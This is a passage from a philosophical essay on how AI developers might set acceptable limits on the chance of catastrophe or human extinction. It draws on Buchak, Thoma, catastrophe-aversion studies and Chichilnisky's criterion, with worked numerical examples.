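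In her 2017 article, Buchak also uses the principle to argue that benefits to the worse off should count for more. Suppose a policy leaves 20 per cent of people with a utility of 1, 50 per cent with 4, 29 per cent with 6 and 1 per cent with 7. The average is 4.01, slightly better than giving everyone 4. With the cautious weights r(p) = p², the policy is worth only 3.10. On this view, an AI that mainly enriched people already well off would have to bring much larger gains to be worth the same risk. Nebel objects in *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* that when outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's method can recommend choices that every rational individual would reject.

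### Must developers defer to the refusers?

Buchak's principle requires us to follow people's own attitudes to risk when we know them, but she leaves open whether this includes unreasonable attitudes. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether to follow the attitude of someone who has told Chanel that they would refuse the pill, since that attitude may be unreasonable.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates this problem with a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a treatment with a 10 per cent chance of losing 18 years. The treatment's average loss is smaller, at 1.8 years, but a cautious patient might still prefer the certain loss. A doctor deciding for this patient could use any reasonable attitude to risk, use one that morality requires, or defer to the patient's own.

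Neither intuition nor ordinary behaviour settles which view is right. Buchak finds it obvious that we should defer, while the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks we may be more cautious for others than they would be for themselves. Thoma cites a 2020 analysis of many experiments in which people were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less.

Thoma argues that the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. If the patient values safety for its own sake, a doctor who chooses the gamble takes away something the patient cares about, even if the gamble succeeds. If caution is only the patient's strategy for living longer, a successful gamble gives the patient everything they wanted. Thoma compares a purely arbitrary strategy to a habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which nobody else has a duty to respect.

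Some of Chanel's refusers may think it is wrong to take money for risking their life. We should respect that value, at least by not forcing the pill on them. Others may have misjudged the odds and refused because one in a billion felt like one in 24. Thoma's arguments for deference don't cover this second group, because she assumes that the person deciding and the person affected agree on the probabilities. Explaining the odds to these refusers would be kinder than basing a policy on their mistake.

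Even if every refusal deserved respect, a developer couldn't defer to everyone, because a global catastrophe would also affect the people who refused the risk. If each person had a veto, one refuser could block a technology that eight billion others wanted. Thoma describes the philosopher Tobey Scharding's proposal that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude to risk would accept it. This avoids the veto, but the average is hard to define if some people would refuse at any odds.

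A more practical way to respect refusals is to give the public a say through its governments. People who object to a risk can then argue and vote against it, though they may lose. This is a reason for developers not to set the limit by themselves, but governments would still have to work out what the limit should be.

### Eight deaths or eight billion

The pill can kill only the person who takes it. If eight billion people each took a pill from a separate pile, about eight of them would die. The chance of more than 20 deaths is about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of none is about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose everyone shares a single pill, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them all. The expected number of deaths is still eight, even though almost certainly nobody would die.

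Each person faces the same chance of death from the separate pills as from the shared one, so someone who cares only about their own survival should treat them alike. A society may still prefer one to the other. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) calls a risk more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out around the same average. Someone who is catastrophe-averse prefers the less spread-out risk, and so would choose the separate pills.

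In experiments, most people are not catastrophe-averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about lives. Thirteen suggest that people prefer the more catastrophic risk, three suggest the opposite, and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20 per cent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents would be worse.

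One explanation is that people dislike condemning anyone to certain death, and a risky option leaves a chance that everyone will live. Another is that each additional death has less emotional effect than the one before. Wording also affects the choice. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When respondents read the options in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred a one-third chance of no deaths to 400 deaths for certain. When respondents read the same options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the certain option.

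These results are weak evidence about AI. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. One of the three studies that found catastrophe aversion was about nuclear accidents, which people probably think are more like an AI disaster than a train crash is.

Extinction also differs from a large accident because nobody is left afterwards. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four planes is defective, should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but if they fly together, hardly anyone in the family will have to mourn the others. Extinction would likewise leave no mourners, but few people would count that in its favour, because it would also end every family and everything people hoped to pass on.

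People don't always think of this loss unprompted. In a 2019 study, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that most people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers drew their attention to the long-term future.

Expected utility theory can count the loss of future generations without any special aversion to catastrophes. If extinction is 1,000 times as bad as the eight billion deaths alone, the acceptable chance of extinction is about 1,000 times smaller for the same benefits. A planner who cares about a long enough future can therefore reach a very strict limit without relying on the pill experiment.

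Buchak's cautious weights don't reliably make the limit stricter once we count future people. Suppose humanity's survival has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of leading to a terrible one worth −400, while extinction is worth 0. Survival has an expected value of 50, but with the weights r(p) = p^2.5 it is worth about −16, so extinction looks better. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers the claim that caution on behalf of future people makes preventing extinction less desirable. He rejects the requirement to be this cautious, partly because no known way of combining different people's interests gives acceptable results here.

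### What Chichilnisky's criterion would require

Chichilnisky designed her criterion to take rare catastrophes seriously, but it doesn't clearly support a stricter limit. Its second term subtracts a fixed amount from a project's value if the project makes a catastrophe possible, so the criterion mainly requires that a risky project bring a large enough benefit.

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, which would make the charge $6 billion. An AI that raised a world output of $120 trillion by 1 per cent for one year would add $1.2 trillion, 200 times the charge.

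Only the ordinary expected loss depends on the probability. It exceeds the fixed charge once the probability is above about 1 in 100,000, and at 5 per cent it is $30 trillion, or 5,000 times the charge. For the risks people actually argue about, the criterion therefore gives almost the same answer as expected utility. It would burden modest projects most. A company whose weather-forecasting AI had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction would have to show that the AI was worth at least $6 billion.

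Even this requirement may disappear. An asteroid could wipe out humanity whether or not anyone builds AI, so extinction is possible under every option. The penalty for possible extinction therefore applies equally to all of them and doesn't affect the choice. A separate penalty for extinction by AI would apply to the first company to make it possible but not to its competitors.

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger also describe the criterion as maximising expected utility subject to a limit on the loss in a catastrophe. This version is more useful for AI. Under it, developers would limit how much damage a system could do, for example by keeping it away from weapons and power grids. But if a system could kill everyone, the limit would rule it out however unlikely that outcome was, and the objections to zero tolerance would apply here too.

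### Why not allow no risk at all?

No option satisfies a zero-tolerance policy. Large asteroids alone carry an average chance of extinction of about 1 in 100 million a year, by Chichilnisky and Eisenberger's figures. That is ten times a yearly limit of one in a billion, so even a world that never built AI would exceed that limit.

Under a more sensible version, developers would choose whichever option has the lowest total chance of extinction. Suppose other dangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and that safe AI would halve it. Waiting ten years would then add about 1 in 2,000 to the chance of extinction. If the AI had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, waiting would make humanity less safe. But if that chance were 5 per cent, waiting would be worthwhile as long as ten years of safety research lowered it below 4.95 per cent.

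Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction has good reason to delay when the risk is several per cent, and may have reason to go ahead when it is tiny. Stefánsson shows that it can be consistent to refuse any chance of catastrophe for a marginal gain, but that doesn't help a developer whose options all carry some chance of catastrophe.

### What a developer could take from the experiment

AI developers can't base a limit on the pill experiment, because none of the plausible explanations for people's answers implies that a company should keep the chance of catastrophe below one in a billion.

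The pill result gives developers a reason not to assume that people consent to a risk because the developers' own calculations favor it. By the usual arithmetic, the reward for taking the pill was worth about 34 million times the risk, yet half of a group with extensive training in statistics refused it. AI's benefits don't outweigh its risks by anything close to that ratio. A chief executive who believes that AI will make everyone rich and has only a small chance of killing them shouldn't assume that everyone would agree to the bargain.

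Developers should also avoid using their own appetite for risk to set limits, because someone who starts an AI company is probably more willing to gamble than most of the people the company puts at risk. Buchak's weights offer a modest correction, under which a company that would otherwise accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would accept only about 1 in 2,500. The company should then ask whether the decision would still look reasonable to someone who gained nothing from AI, and how it could share the gains with that person.

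Developers could also find out what risks people would accept. Ziosi and colleagues list how to determine acceptable risk among the open problems of AI risk management, and a better survey could help. It would describe a specific benefit, such as a cure for most cancers, and present chances of catastrophe from one in ten to one in a billion. Respondents would say at which of these chances they would want development to stop, and whether their answer would change if waiting ten years made AI safer. If most people's limit were 1 in 10,000, a company that put its own risk at 5 per cent would know that the public had not accepted that risk.
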